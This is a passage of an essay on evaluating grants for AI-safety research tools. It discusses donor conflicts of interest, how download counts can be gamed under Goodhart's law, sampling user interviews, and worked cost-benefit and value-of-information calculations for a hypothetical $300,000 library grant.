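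Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave another $6,800 for SAELens and related projects. In Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, he says that Decode provides valuable infrastructure and that David Chanin would bring research expertise, which Decode needed because Curt, its main member with a research background, had decided to leave. He doesn't mention how many people use SAELens. Decode also received $133,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn for general support, which doesn't commit it to any particular output.

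These decisions relied mainly on donors' knowledge of the people involved. That is reasonable for small sums in a small field, and Nanda knows these tools well, but it also means the donor may be a user or creator of the tool. When Nanda gave $13,000 towards the new loading system for TransformerLens, he disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit. That grant is better documented publicly than the one for dashboards. Bryce Meyer promised a test version within two months, and later reported on Manifund that it was out and covered 90 per cent of the old version's uses. An outside check of a few of those uses would have cost little.

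### When money depends on a measure

Downloads are useful as a rough signal partly because few developers have much to gain by inflating them. Tying a grant to the count gives developers a reason to inflate it. Suppose tool A has 40 user groups and 4,000 downloads a month, and tool B has 20 user groups and 2,000 downloads. B's developer sets up ten containers that each reinstall the package every hour. This adds 7,200 downloads in a 30-day month, bringing B to 9,200 and making it appear more than twice as popular as A. A measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law.

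A developer can raise a package's download count without cheating. Weekly releases attract more downloads by mirrors, and splitting one package into three can triple the count. A team may also write another beginner's tutorial when its most important users need a secure sandbox. Osborne and colleagues warn that projects may neglect important work to improve whatever a funder measures. Some participants in the Ithaka S+R workshop proposed an "impact factor" for research software, which would have the same weakness once universities rewarded it.

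It is better for funders to pay for use that is hard to fake, and to keep downloads for spotting trends. Paying for repository stars instead of downloads doesn't help, because stars can be bought. Even accepted code changes, which need a maintainer's approval, become less informative if a programmer earns more by splitting one change into five.

Interviews work well if the funder chooses whom to interview. The Inspect Evals team asked for supporting statements and included all those it received in its application. Five appear to come from staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which was already paying for the project, and three from people who had contributed code. The application also lists METR, RAND and the American institute CAISI as users, but includes no statements from them. The praise may be sincere, but a funder would learn more by choosing interviewees from papers, bug reports and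 projects that depend on the tool.

A few random interviews can expose a badly inflated list. If an applicant lists 40 user groups and 12 of them don't use the tool, the chance that five randomly chosen groups include at least one of the 12 is

$$1-\frac{\binom{28}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}}\approx0.85$$

The interviewer can ask each group to show a saved log or the line of code that calls the tool, and to say what annoys them about the tool. Inspect Evals gathered such complaints from eight government staff, and heard that people repeated its quality checks because they didn't fully trust the tests. Someone who had never run the software would find it hard to invent a complaint like that. A user's willingness to contribute money or an engineer's time is even stronger evidence, although small groups may have neither to spare.

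### Supporting tools with few users

A new tool has no users yet, and a specialised one may never have many. CZI EOSS's guide to measuring impact says that a project can deliberately aim for a narrow effect and that this "can be a very good thing". A minimum of 50 user groups would exclude a program for finding hidden goals in the most capable models, which might have only four possible users, all at AI companies.

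Fixed targets can also discourage useful changes of plan. Lin abandoned the Neuronpedia game for a research tool, and Chen later called his $2,500 grant to the project one of his most prescient. If Chen had tied the funding to the number of players, Lin would have had a reason to keep improving the game. For early work, a funder can ask what the developer learned and whether anyone outside the team has tried the result, and wait until the second grant to ask for user counts.

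Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* goes further and argues that a few successes can justify a whole programme. One of its examples is a $143,000 grant that launched the research group Timaeus, which later merged into an organisation that won $160 million from another funder. A few large successes can outweigh many failures, but a list of successes doesn't show how much the failures cost. The larger grant is evidence that another funder had confidence in the organisation, not that its work made AI safer. A complete list of grants and outcomes would strengthen the argument.

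Reporting takes time away from the work. When Lin asked for $250,000, he was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all of Neuronpedia's programming, design and support himself. Slow decisions are also a problem for grantees, and Manifund lists them among their main complaints. Funders could limit spending on checks and reports to about 2 per cent of each grant. For a $6,800 grant, that is $136, enough for a short message with a link to the result. For a $300,000 grant, it is $6,000, which would pay for an outside trial and several interviews.

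### Deciding on a $300,000 grant

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical interpretability library from the section on estimating use ask for $300,000. The middle estimates were 360 user groups and 90 affected groups, meaning those that couldn't have done their work without the library. The grant would cost about $833 per user group or $3,333 per affected group. The first figure makes the grant look cheaper because it also counts the 270 groups that could have done their work without the library.

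If the funder is willing to pay up to $5,000 per affected group, it needs at least 60 of them. The earlier estimates ranged from 18 to 240:

| Affected groups | Cost per affected group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | $16,667 | Decline |
| 45 | $6,667 | Decline |
| 90 | $3,333 | Fund |
| 150 | $2,000 | Fund |
| 240 | $1,250 | Fund |

All these figures hold only if the library would disappear without the grant. If its developers would keep working on it at weekends, and 60 of the 90 groups would still get what they need, the grant affects only 30 groups and costs $10,000 for each. The funder should then decline, even though the library is just as useful. Asking applicants what they will do if they are turned down may therefore be more valuable than asking anything about the number of users.

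If the library really would disappear, the funder can work out whether more research is worth paying for. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of 36 affected groups, a 40 per cent chance of 90 and a 30 per cent chance of 150. At $5,000 per group, the expected benefit is

$$0.3\times180{,}000+0.4\times450{,}000+0.3\times750{,}000=459{,}000$$

That exceeds the $300,000 cost, so the funder should approve the grant if it has to decide today. Perfect information would change the decision only in the first case, where it would prevent a loss of $120,000, so it is worth 30 per cent of $120,000, or $36,000. A real survey is worth less because it would leave some doubt. The funder could sensibly spend $10,000 on one, but not $50,000.

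Counting every group equally can still lead to the wrong answer. Suppose 89 of the 90 affected groups each gain $2,000 worth of research, and the last is a company that uses the library to check its most capable model before release. If the funder values that check at $500,000, the total benefit is $678,000. Without the company, the benefit is $178,000 and the grant isn't worth making.

The decision then depends on whether the company needs the library. The funder breaks even if the chance that it does is about 24 per cent, since 0.244 × $500,000 covers the missing $122,000. Surveying the other 89 groups would do little to settle this, and the funder would learn much more by spending an hour with the engineer who runs the check and the manager who acts on the result. The funder should also ask whether the company would pay for the library's maintenance itself, because then the $300,000 could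 go to a tool whose users can't afford to maintain it.
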